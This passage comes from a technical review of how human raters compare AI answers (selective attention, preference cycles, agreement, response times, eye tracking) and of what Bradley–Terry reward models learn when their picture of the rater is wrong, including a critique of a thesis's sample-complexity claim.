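| Open | 73% | 73% | 60% | 60% |
| Pointy | 78% | 77% | 59% | 60% |
| Sporty | 78% | 80% | 59% | 59% |
| Comfortable | 77% | 78% | 56% | 58% |

The two models were about equally accurate. Their accuracies differed by one or two percentage points, which is no more than the variation between splits (standard deviations of 2 to 5 points). Bower and Balzano see this as support for their model because it matched the all-features model while using fewer features per pair.

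But we would expect a similar result if people used every feature. Many visual features overlap, so the ones on which two shoes differ most can contain most of the information in the rest. Software also measured these features, and people may not notice any of them individually. Each question named a single attribute, so raters had little need to weigh one quality against another, and selective attention should matter most when people make such tradeoffs.

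The shoe data can't test transitivity at all, because there are no three shoes for which people compared all three pairs.

### Consistent raters can still produce a majority cycle

A cycle in choices pooled from different people is even weaker evidence about any individual. Suppose three raters compare the AI answers from the earlier example, whose scores for accuracy, brevity and warmth were (3, 2, 0) for A, (0, 3, 2) for B and (2, 0, 3) for C. The first rater cares only about accuracy and ranks the answers A, C, B. The second cares only about brevity and ranks them B, A, C. The third cares only about warmth and ranks them C, B, A. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer A to C, and two prefer C to B. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each rater follows the all-features model with fixed weights and never makes an error.

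This cycle runs opposite to the one that top-1 selection produced, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If we know the answers' features, the direction of a cycle can help us tell disagreement between raters from selective attention within each rater. Its strength can also help, because the triangle inequality applies to a mixture of people just as it does to one person's changing rankings. Consistent raters therefore can't produce a cycle whose three majorities average more than two thirds.

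With three raters, a cycle of this kind occurs only if each rater agrees with exactly two of the three choices in the cycle and each rejects a different one. If all six possible rankings are equally likely, this happens in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%. Raters who share some standards of quality should produce such cycles less often.

### Do people choose in cycles among AI answers?

Direct measurements of cycles in human choices among AI answers are hard to find, and the usual ways of collecting preferences make cycles hard to measure. A rater who ranks several answers can't report a cycle, for example, and other common sources of preference data have similar limitations.

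*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three of these sources into 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. At least 95% of the preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people wrote most of the answers. An answer counts as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Because scores are single numbers, the vote-based preferences can't show A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, even if every voter chose in cycles.

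Another source is Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt and choose between answers from two AI models. Each prompt normally gets only two answers, so there is no third answer to complete a cycle. We could check whether the models form a cycle across many prompts, but this would combine choices made by different people on different prompts.

To find out whether individual raters choose in cycles, researchers would have to show the same person all three pairs many times. If the test has to rule out mixtures of rankings, they would need about 40 choices per pair for an 80% chance of detecting a cycle as strong as the 82%, 77% and 71% in the example. Tversky could ask for 20 choices per pair because gambles are quick to read and easy to confuse with one another. A rater who has read the same three essays dozens of times will probably remember earlier choices and repeat them.

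Jahan and colleagues tested whether a simple model can predict preferences between answers. They scored the answers on nine features, including completeness, factual accuracy and grammar, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences in these scores. This all-features model predicted people's choices about as well as leading AI judges did, with the largest positive weights on coherence and completeness. An all-features model can therefore be useful for AI answers, but people may not have considered all nine features every time. A similar data set with all three pairs for each triple of answers would be a good place to test top-t selection, because the nine features have names and plausible meanings.

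### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

AI judges can compare every pair without getting tired, so their consistency is much easier to measure. Jahan and colleagues found intransitive choices at rates of 4.7% to 15.3%. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

Choices can form cycles at these rates even when the underlying preferences are not cyclic. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the rewards of three answers are evenly spaced. If the judge picks the better of two neighboring answers 84% of the time, the judge's choices will form a cycle in about 5% of triples. At 70%, cycles will appear in about 15% of triples. Repeating each comparison would show how much of the observed rate is due to this randomness.

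An AI judge that always makes the same choice when shown the same pair in the same order can also produce cycles. If it picks the first answer whenever two are close in quality, and we show it three similar answers as A before B, B before C and C before A, its choices will form a cycle. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal this preference. Neither randomness nor a preference for the first answer involves selective attention, and an AI judge's rate of cycles is not an estimate of the human rate.

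## What else shapes the choices of people who rate AI outputs?

Bower and Balzano's salient-feature model drops one assumption of the all-features model, that raters use every feature every time. It keeps the others and adds new ones about which features raters use. With top-t selection, it assumes that:

- the researcher knows the features that raters judge by
- every rater uses the same features for a given pair
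- only the size of the differences between the items determines which features raters use
- the ignored features have no effect on the choice
- all raters share one set of weights
- comparisons are independent
- the compared pairs are a random sample of all possible pairs

Most studies of people who rate AI answers had other aims, but together they provide evidence on all seven.

### Which features do raters judge by?

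Bower and Balzano had measurements of every district and shoe. For AI answers, a researcher must first decide which properties to measure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) chose ten kinds of error, including refusals, repetition and factual mistakes. One group of crowdworkers marked these errors in 900 texts, most of them by language models, and another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then predicted the ratings from the errors, using a penalty that drops unimportant features.

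Six of the ten errors affected the ratings. Refusing to answer lowered them most, while factual mistakes had a much smaller weight. Raters may not care much about factual mistakes, or they may not notice them. The small weight could also come from poor measurement, since random errors in measuring a feature usually shrink its estimated weight. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on refusals but only 0.64 on factual mistakes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

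Raters' overall impressions can also change how they see individual features. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these as containing more factual mistakes and self-contradictions, although neither kind of error depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick opinion of an answer and then find faults that fit it. If so, features that a rater ignores can still affect the choice. For example, a rater who compares two answers only on accuracy may judge the irrelevant one to be less accurate.

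Researchers can also ask raters for their reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify raters' written explanations. About 90% mentioned qualities close to those on the project's list, such as helpfulness and correctness. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. Raters had instructions to focus on substance, and the low figures may mean that they followed them. But people don't always know what influences them, and they may leave out reasons they were told to ignore.

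### Confident answers and hidden errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told language models to answer authoritatively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the quality of 1,500 answers, marked errors in them and judged their tone. The researchers also checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

Crowdworkers missed many factual mistakes, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual mistakes in cautious answers than in answers with the models' usual tone, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels may not be entirely neutral. Still, the result is good evidence that a confident tone makes errors harder to notice.

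Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show that tone caused the higher ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. The answers models wrote when instructed to be cautious received the lowest ratings, but they also tended to be shorter.

A confident tone is easier to notice than a factual error. A rater can recognize the tone from the first sentence, but may have to look up a date to find out that it is wrong. Top-t selection leaves out this difference because it models raters as noticing a feature when the answers differ on it, however easy or hard it is to see.

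The distinction matters in the earlier example of a cycle, with weights of 0.5 on accuracy, 0.4 on brevity and 0.3 on warmth. Suppose raters can't judge accuracy at all, but use both of the other features in every comparison:

| Comparison | Top-1 selection | Accuracy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 82% | B wins 73% |
| B against C | B wins 77% | B wins 71% |
| C against A | C wins 71% | C wins 52% |

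When accuracy is hidden, the majorities give the order B, C, A, the reverse of the true order. These raters follow an all-features model in which accuracy has a weight of zero, so there is no cycle and a test of transitivity can't detect the problem. Bower and Balzano's general model allows a selection function that always leaves out accuracy, but the weight of accuracy would then not be identifiable.

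### Length, format and order

Raters often prefer longer answers. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), the preferred answers had significantly more words than the rejected ones. This doesn't prove a bias toward length, because longer answers can be more informative. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers in that study attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

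An average preference for length can hide disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of human judgments, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that raters often disagreed about how much detail an answer should contain. They also disagreed about whether to use paragraphs, lists or sections with headings. A single weight on length or formatting can't represent raters who want opposite things.

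The order of presentation seems to matter less. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three people compared each of 1,000 pairs of answers, shown in random order. The raters showed no overall tendency to choose the first or the second answer. With nearly 3,000 choices, a preference of more than about 3 percentage points for one position would probably have shown up. Some raters could still have favored the first answer and others the second, with their preferences canceling out.

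### Where raters look

De Langis and colleagues recorded what raters read by blurring all the text except a small area around the mouse pointer. Raters often decided without reading both answers to the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. In 54% of trials, they went back to text they had already read, most often in the answer they eventually chose.

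Rereading did not correlate with how similar two answers were, although the researchers had expected that people might reread more when the answers were similar. Raters also focused on different words. When two raters chose the same answer, both had focused on only 16% of the words that either had focused on, compared with 13% when they disagreed. This is only weak evidence against the assumption that everyone uses the same features, because two people can judge the same feature from different words. For example, one rater could notice a careless tone in the first paragraph and another could notice it in the third.

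In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where people looked while they asked chatbots about topics of their choice. On average, people paid most attention to the early part of an answer. They concentrated on the opening words of the answer on the right of the screen, but in the answer on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Individuals differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer.

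These patterns suggest that attention depends heavily on layout and on where information appears. A rater can't notice even a large difference in a paragraph they never read. Top-t selection fits shoe photographs better, because a person can take in many features at a glance.

Using reading behavior raised the accuracy of Chang and colleagues' predictions of raters' choices from about 55% to 64% on 695 comparisons. The 64% figure is probably somewhat too high, because they selected the 50 most useful measurements from all the data, including the comparisons used for testing. People may also look longer at an answer because they have already decided to choose it. In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, 74% of the raters who reread anything returned to their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm the decision.

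Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a more precise eye tracker in a laboratory with 24 participants and found that people spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. But participants saw the answers one at a time, and the researchers had picked the two most contrasting answers to each prompt. The "preferred" and "rejected" labels also came from the original data set, not from the participants' own choices. A computer model that predicts eye movements from the text alone reproduced part of the difference, so some of it comes from the wording rather than the comparison.

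None of these three studies supports the idea that raters select the features on which answers differ most, but none tested it directly. A better test would put the same factual error at the start of an answer for some raters and at the end for others. The difference in accuracy would be the same in both cases, so top-t selection would predict the same choices. If raters penalized the error more when it came first, that would show that visibility matters too.

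### Do faster choices reveal stronger preferences?

If people decide faster when their preferences are stronger, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assumed for gambles, response times could show how much a rater prefers one answer to another. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) tried to use response times to train a reward model. They ranked comparisons by speed, separately for each rater to allow for slow and fast readers, and trained the model to give larger reward gaps to faster choices.

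The method worked on simulated data but not on MultiPref, where response times provided no useful signal. MultiPref's raters also had to explain their choices and answer other questions about each pair, which may have obscured the time they spent deciding. Measuring preference strength by the agreement among each pair's four raters instead raised the model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, and the model needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match an ordinary reward model.

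De Langis and colleagues found that people who disagreed about a pair read it slightly more slowly, as expected, averaging 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for people who agreed. The interface slowed everyone down, so these times may not carry over to ordinary rating work.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using response times to recover the average preference of a group of anonymous raters whose preferences differ. It points out that standard preference data sets for language models don't yet record response times, although doing so would take little effort. Response times can show how difficult a choice was, but not which feature decided it.

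### How often do raters agree?

Two raters choosing between the same two answers often agree only slightly more than the 50% of the time expected if they chose at random. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two raters agreed 56% of the time. De Langis and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters choose each side about equally often, this corresponds to agreement on 62% to 63% of pairs.

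Other projects report Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale. They weight it so that large disagreements count more than small ones. The figures vary enormously:

| Data | Judgment | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, from Zhang and colleagues | Which answer is better, and by how much | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels, from Zhang and colleagues | Difference between two helpfulness scores | 0.39 |
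| HelpSteer2, before selection | Helpfulness of one answer | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2, after selection | Helpfulness of one answer | 0.71 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Which answer is better, and by how much | 0.89 |

Much of the variation in agreement can come from how projects select their labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes collecting up to five labels for each answer, keeping the three that agreed most, and having people review them. Selection alone can produce high agreement. If five people each toss a coin, at least three coins always match, so keeping three matching coins gives perfect agreement by chance. On a five-point scale, selection still raises agreement, but by less. The kappa of 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) may therefore reflect the selection of labels as much as how often people naturally agree.

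Raters don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. As in Birnbaum's example, this implies an error rate of 20% if everyone makes errors at the same rate on every pair. Raters repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model predicts such a difference, but this one could be due to chance because there were so few comparisons.

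Two raters with identical preferences and error rates of 20% would also agree 68% of the time. The 62% to 63% agreement in de Langis and colleagues' data is not much lower, so people may disagree largely because each is inconsistent. However, the two projects used different kinds of questions, and the repeat rate comes from only ten people. To separate inconsistency from differences of opinion, researchers would have to ask the same group about the same pairs more than once.

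### Is disagreement a matter of taste?

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects real differences between raters. Leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then examined 50 of these pairs from each collection and recorded one or more likely causes of disagreement for each pair.

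| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

One rater may want a short recommendation on whether to buy a gold or silver necklace, while another may want a list of things to consider. Raters with the same tastes can also disagree when a prompt is ambiguous and they interpret it differently.

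This is useful evidence about what the answers differ on, but it doesn't show that raters would repeat their choices. The amount of disagreement doesn't show this either, because four raters with identical preferences and error rates of 20% would split on 59% of pairs, which is more than Zhang and colleagues found.

Stronger evidence comes from pairs in which raters on both sides considered their preferred answer significantly better. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Random errors on close decisions would rarely produce such conflicts, so these raters probably used different weights or noticed different things. For example, if only one of two raters notices a serious error in an answer, they may strongly prefer opposite answers.

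Raters may also interpret the question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater might answer consistently, so repeating the comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem. The remedy would be to ask a clearer question rather than to build a separate reward model for each person.

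### Repeated judgments and selected pairs

One rater's judgments may not be independent of each other. Hosking and colleagues confirmed that earlier exposure can influence raters' judgments, an effect known as priming. A rater's habits also affect their choices across questions, regardless of the order.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had scored the same or similar material more than once. In the PRISM dataset, one person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a greeting from the chatbot, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

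These are scores rather than comparisons, and some of the variation may come from how people use a 100-point scale. A greeting also gives raters little to judge. But the errors may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings averaging 13 points higher than the other half's. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale's limits could explain part of this pattern, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

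The compared pairs are rarely a random sample. Liu and colleagues note that developers often choose the next comparison based on earlier results. Some researchers also leave out difficult cases. The public version of HelpSteer2 excludes examples with high disagreement, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where raters found one answer much better.

Choosing pairs for their features doesn't by itself bias the maximum likelihood estimate if the model is correct, although it can affect coverage. Dropping pairs because of how raters voted is more harmful. Suppose four raters each pick the better answer 80% of the time, and we keep only the unanimous pairs. The raters pick the better answer in 99.6% of the pairs we keep, which makes the utility gap look four times as large as it is.

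### Bringing raters closer to a model

Developers could try to get raters to choose the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple delivery game. Players drive a vehicle across a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one point for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers taught people these rewards and then asked them to choose between two short paths.

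They compared two models of how people make this choice. Under the partial-return model, people add up the rewards along each path, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for clips of robots and Atari games. Under the regret model, people consider how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination. One path collects two coins in three moves and ends seven moves from the destination. The other goes three moves straight toward the destination. The first path has a partial return of −1 and the second −3, so the partial-return model predicts that people choose the first path 88% of the time. But the detour lowers the best possible final score from 44 to 42. The first path therefore has a regret of 2 and the second has none, so the regret model predicts that people choose the second path 88% of the time.

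The researchers tried three ways of moving people toward one model or the other, and compared each with a control group:

- They displayed the partial return or regret of each path.
- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose. In a follow-up experiment, people learned the method in the delivery game and then applied it in a different game.
- They changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that "reflects better decision-making."

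They then measured how well the intended model predicted people's choices, and whether a reward function learned from those choices led to better play.

| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention/control) | Choices closer to the model? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No |
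| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the quantities worked for both models, but a developer can't do this in practice because calculating them requires the reward function the developer wants to learn. Training also worked for both models within the same game. Training in regret didn't carry over to the new game, possibly because the calculations tired people out. The control group in the new game also already followed the regret model fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. Its choices fit the regret model better than the choices of people trained in partial return fit the partial-return model.

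Changing the question had smaller effects that were hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with." They hoped this would make people consider both the rewards so far and the prospects from where the path ended. The wording didn't move choices significantly toward a model that combines the two, but it did move them significantly toward the regret model.

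The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. The statistical tests compared individual choices, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results more than the p-values suggest. The evidence is strongest for the display experiment, which had about 40 people per group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test top-t selection or ask people to compare chatbot answers. Partial return and regret usually make the same predictions when raters compare single answers to the same prompt. Still, developers could use similar methods to change which features raters consider, such as asking them to check the facts or to score accuracy, brevity and warmth separately before choosing. Either method should make raters less likely to overlook a feature.

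For most AI answers, it would be harder to tell whether the change was an improvement, because there is no correct reward to check the learned one against. In the delivery game, the researchers could make that check because they had given people the rewards. If a new question leads raters to choose differently, it may have helped them express what they already wanted, or it may have changed what they were judging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow.

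## What does a reward model learn when its picture of the rater is wrong?

Raters may overlook features, disagree with each other or choose in cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), but developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry reward anyway. With enough data, the fitted weights converge to the values that best fit the raters' choices, which may differ from the raters' own weights.

### The closest imitation

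Suppose raters prefer one answer to another with probability p, and the fitted model predicts q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when q equals p and grows as the difference between them increases. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data the reward-model loss equals a constant plus the average of D over the compared pairs. If some reward function reproduces every choice rate, minimizing the loss finds it. Otherwise, minimizing the loss finds the reward function with the smallest average D, which may fit some pairs worse in order to fit others better.

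The three AI answers that formed a cycle under top-1 selection show how bad the compromise can be. Their scores for accuracy, brevity and warmth are (3, 2, 0) for A, (0, 3, 2) for B and (2, 0, 3) for C, and the rater's weights are (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). If raters compare each pair equally often, the best all-features fit makes these predictions:

| First answer wins | Actual choices | Best all-features fit | If raters used every feature |
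|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 82% | 55.2% | 62% |
| B against C | 77% | 50.3% | 48% |
| C against A | 71% | 44.5% | 40% |

The fitted utility gaps must add up to zero around the loop, so no weights can closely match all three choice rates. The fitted model's average loss is 0.689, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every choice. The salient-feature model that produced the choices has a loss of 0.539.

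We can work out the fitted order from the win rates, because at the best fit each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. The actual rates were 55% for A, 47.5% for B and 47.1% for C, so the fit ranks the answers A, B, C, even though C's true utility is higher than B's (1.9 against 1.8).

More data makes this mistake more likely. The all-features fit puts B above C about 56% of the time with 1,000 comparisons, 93% of the time with 100,000, and almost always with a million. The salient-feature model puts C above B about 73% of the time with 1,000 comparisons and almost always with 100,000.

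The compromise also depends on which pairs raters see, whereas with a correct model the choice of pairs affects only the estimate's precision. Suppose half of all comparisons are between C and A, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. The best fit then ranks C first, although A is still the best answer.

The result depends even on how "closest" is defined. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) fits utilities by minimizing the squared error between their gaps and the observed log-odds. The log-odds around the cycle are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, so A gets a utility of 0.2, and B and C now tie at −0.1.

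A Bradley–Terry model can fit the comparisons perfectly even when its rewards don't describe anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit is exact whenever the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, for example if a developer labels every answer from a strong model "chosen" and every answer from a weak model "rejected." An answer's reward is then the logarithm of how many times more often the strong model gives it than the weak one does. If the strong model uses a list 60% of the time and the weak one 20%, and nothing else distinguishes the answers, a list earns 1.8 more reward than plain text, even if no one prefers lists.

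### Importance and attention

A rough calculation shows where the all-features estimate got stuck in Bower and Balzano's top-1 simulation. If choices are close to even and the features are uncorrelated, the fitted weight on a feature is approximately

true weight × share of that feature's squared differences in the pairs where raters use it

With ten normally distributed features that are equally likely to stand out, this share is about 38% for each. The fit therefore shrinks every weight to about 38% of its true value. The resulting error is about 62% of the true weight vector's length, and more data can't remove it. But shrinking all the weights equally doesn't change the ranking, so an all-features fit can have very inaccurate weights and still order most items correctly.

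The ranking of features by weight becomes less reliable when raters notice some features more often than others. Suppose accuracy and warmth both have a true weight of 0.5, but raters notice accuracy 10% of the time and warmth 60% of the time. The fitted weights are then about 0.05 and 0.3. A developer would conclude that raters care six times as much about warmth as about accuracy, when they care about both equally but notice warmth more often.

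The salient-feature model avoids this problem only if its selection function is right. Bower and Balzano treat a wrong value of t, the number of selected features, as another kind of misspecification. In the three-answer example, if we fit a top-2 model to choices produced by top-1 selection, the inputs are (3, 0, −2), (−2, 3, 0) and (0, −2, 3). Weights of about (1.25, 1.23, 1.12) reproduce all three choice rates exactly, although the true weights are (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The fitted weights also rank the answers A, B, C, which is the same mistake the all-features fit makes.

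The error shows up only in comparisons other than these three. If two answers differ only by one unit of accuracy, the top-2 weights predict that the more accurate one wins 78% of the time, while the true figure is 62%. Researchers who choose t by its fit therefore need to test it on pairs they didn't use to estimate the weights.

### Raters with hidden differences

Disagreement between raters can also make a single reward misleading, even if each rater ranks answers consistently. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job offer. The chatbot can give a direct recommendation, a balanced list of considerations or a refusal. Sixty percent of the raters rank the answers in that order. The other 40% put the list first, the refusal second and the recommendation last.

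| Answer | Against recommendation | Against list | Against refusal | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| List | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the recommendation to each alternative, but the fitted model gives the list the highest reward. It predicts that the list beats the recommendation 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

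The reward follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics back to Zermelo's work on chess. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) restated the result for RLHF in a paper on "hidden context," which is information that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input.

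The proof extends the argument about average win rates. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate matches its actual average. Raising an answer's reward while holding the others fixed would raise its predicted win rate against every other answer, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, a separate reward for each answer, and that both answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

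This rule favors broadly acceptable answers, which may be what a developer wants. But the outcome also depends on which alternatives the raters see. Without the refusal, the recommendation would beat the list 60% to 40%. Adding near-copies of the list can also change the winner. If the chatbot produced four versions of the list that raters liked equally, each would win 40% of comparisons against the recommendation, 50% against each of the other three versions and 100% against the refusal. That averages 58%, so the recommendation would come first with 60%.

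Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors. It keeps the rewards stable when someone adds near-copies, but developers must first decide how to measure similarity. They also note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. The voting rule then counts how many majority contests each answer wins, and the recommendation would win both of its contests.

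None of these rules accounts for how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters prefer P to Q by a utility gap of 1, and 30% prefer Q to P by a gap of 4. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, P wins about 52% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. Yet Q's average utility across raters is higher by 0.5. Halpern and colleagues explain that choice rates alone can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility, because the logistic curve compresses large gaps.

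A linear reward can also rank one answer above another that every rater prefers, according to a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues that Halpern and colleagues report. Suppose length is the only feature, and answers P and R are one and ten units longer than a short answer Q. Everyone ranks them P, Q, R, because a little detail helps but rambling doesn't. The two comparisons with R involve much larger differences in length, so they dominate the fit and make the weight on length about −0.36, which gives Q a higher reward than P. The Borda count would never rank an answer above one that everyone prefers, but the fitted reward is sure to match the Borda ranking only when each answer can have its own reward.

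### Does a slightly wrong model need far more data?

In these examples, a wrong model of the rater changes the value the estimate converges to, but the estimate still converges at the usual 1/√m rate, where m is the number of comparisons. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (University of Hong Kong, 2026), claims that any departure from the Bradley–Terry model also greatly increases the number of comparisons needed.

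The claim concerns n items without features, each with its own utility, compared in pairs drawn uniformly at random. Let Δ be the smallest utility gap between two items, and let γ be the largest difference between an actual choice probability and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model's prediction. According to the thesis, ranking the items takes on the order of n log n/Δ² comparisons if γ is zero, but at least on the order of n²/γ² in the worst case for any γ above zero.

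This can't be right, because the second formula requires more comparisons as the departure gets smaller. In the thesis's example of 500 items with Δ = 0.008, the first formula gives about 49 million comparisons. If γ is one in a billion, the departure changes at most 0.05 of those 49 million choices on average. At least 95% of the time, the data would be identical to data from true Bradley–Terry raters, so a method that works for those raters would work almost as often here. The second formula still requires 2.5 × 10²³ comparisons.

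An appendix limits the claim to γ above Δ/n, but this restriction isn't enough to make the claim correct. Just above this threshold, n log n/Δ² comparisons multiplied by γ² is about (log n)/n, which goes to zero as n grows. If choice probabilities stay bounded away from 0 and 1, no statistical test could then reliably distinguish the data from Bradley–Terry data, so the required number of comparisons can't jump there.

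The proof has errors that explain the impossible result. The appendix derives a minimum of log n/(4γ²) comparisons and then treats this as n²/γ². For 500 items, the second expression is about 160,000 times as large. The main text uses a different argument, but its inequalities lead to a minimum of order n²γ²/Δ². This minimum falls to zero as γ does, so it doesn't imply a jump either.

Learning can require on the order of n² comparisons if we drop the Bradley–Terry model and estimate each pair of items separately. With 500 items there are 124,750 pairs. Estimating each choice rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes up to 2,500 comparisons per pair, or 312 million in total. We would need this many to allow for any pattern of preferences, but not to handle a small departure from Bradley–Terry.

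In Guo's simulations with γ = 0.01, the number of comparisons needed rose from 15,329 for 100 items to 387,241 for 500. This 25-fold increase for five times as many items is consistent with n² growth. With γ = 0, the number rose from 1,847 to 19,412. Misspecification may therefore have greatly increased the number of comparisons needed in this setup, but as Guo acknowledges, measurements at a particular γ can't confirm a jump at γ = 0.

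According to a related theorem in the thesis, misspecification hurts direct preference optimization (DPO) more than RLHF with a separate reward model. The proof requires that the reward network can represent something close to the true reward, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Both methods use the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so with unlimited data and enough flexibility they converge to the same closest fit to the comparison data. In the simulations with γ = 0.1, RLHF with a medium-sized reward network scored higher than DPO (0.872 against 0.821), but the theorem doesn't explain why.

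### What counts as error?

Researchers have proposed several remedies, which differ in what they treat as a mistake and what as a real preference. The table applies them to the three answers in the cycle, where the true order is A, C, B.

| Approach | Treated as error | Treated as real preference | Result for the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-features fit | The cycle, disagreement and random variation | One overall score per answer | A, B, C |
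| Salient-feature model | Neglect of some features | Fixed weights on every feature | A, C, B if t is right |
| Ranked and cyclic parts | Random variation | Both the ranking and the cycle | A first, B and C tied, plus a cycle |
| Nash solution | Nothing in the choice rates | How often each answer beats each other one | C 40%, A 34%, B 26% |
| Markov chain | Nothing in the choice rates | The odds in each comparison | A 36%, C 33%, B 31% |
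| Separate rewards | Each rater's own inconsistency | Differences between raters | Can't reproduce the cycle |

Of the approaches here, only modeling attention is meant to recover a ranking that people's choices distort. It brought the estimated ranking of legislative districts closer to people's own rankings, but made no clear difference for shoes. If people have no underlying ranking, the model corrects choices that weren't mistaken.

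### Models that keep the cycle

A general preference model gives each answer a vector instead of a single reward. It computes a pair's log-odds from products of the two vectors, arranged so that swapping the answers reverses the sign. The model can represent cyclic preferences, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that it can make simple rankings hard to represent. With two numbers per answer, no answer can beat every member of a cycle. Longer vectors make this possible for some cycles, but for any fixed length there are cycles that no answer can beat in full.

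Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward:

log-odds that A beats B = R(A) − R(B) + cyclic term(A, B)

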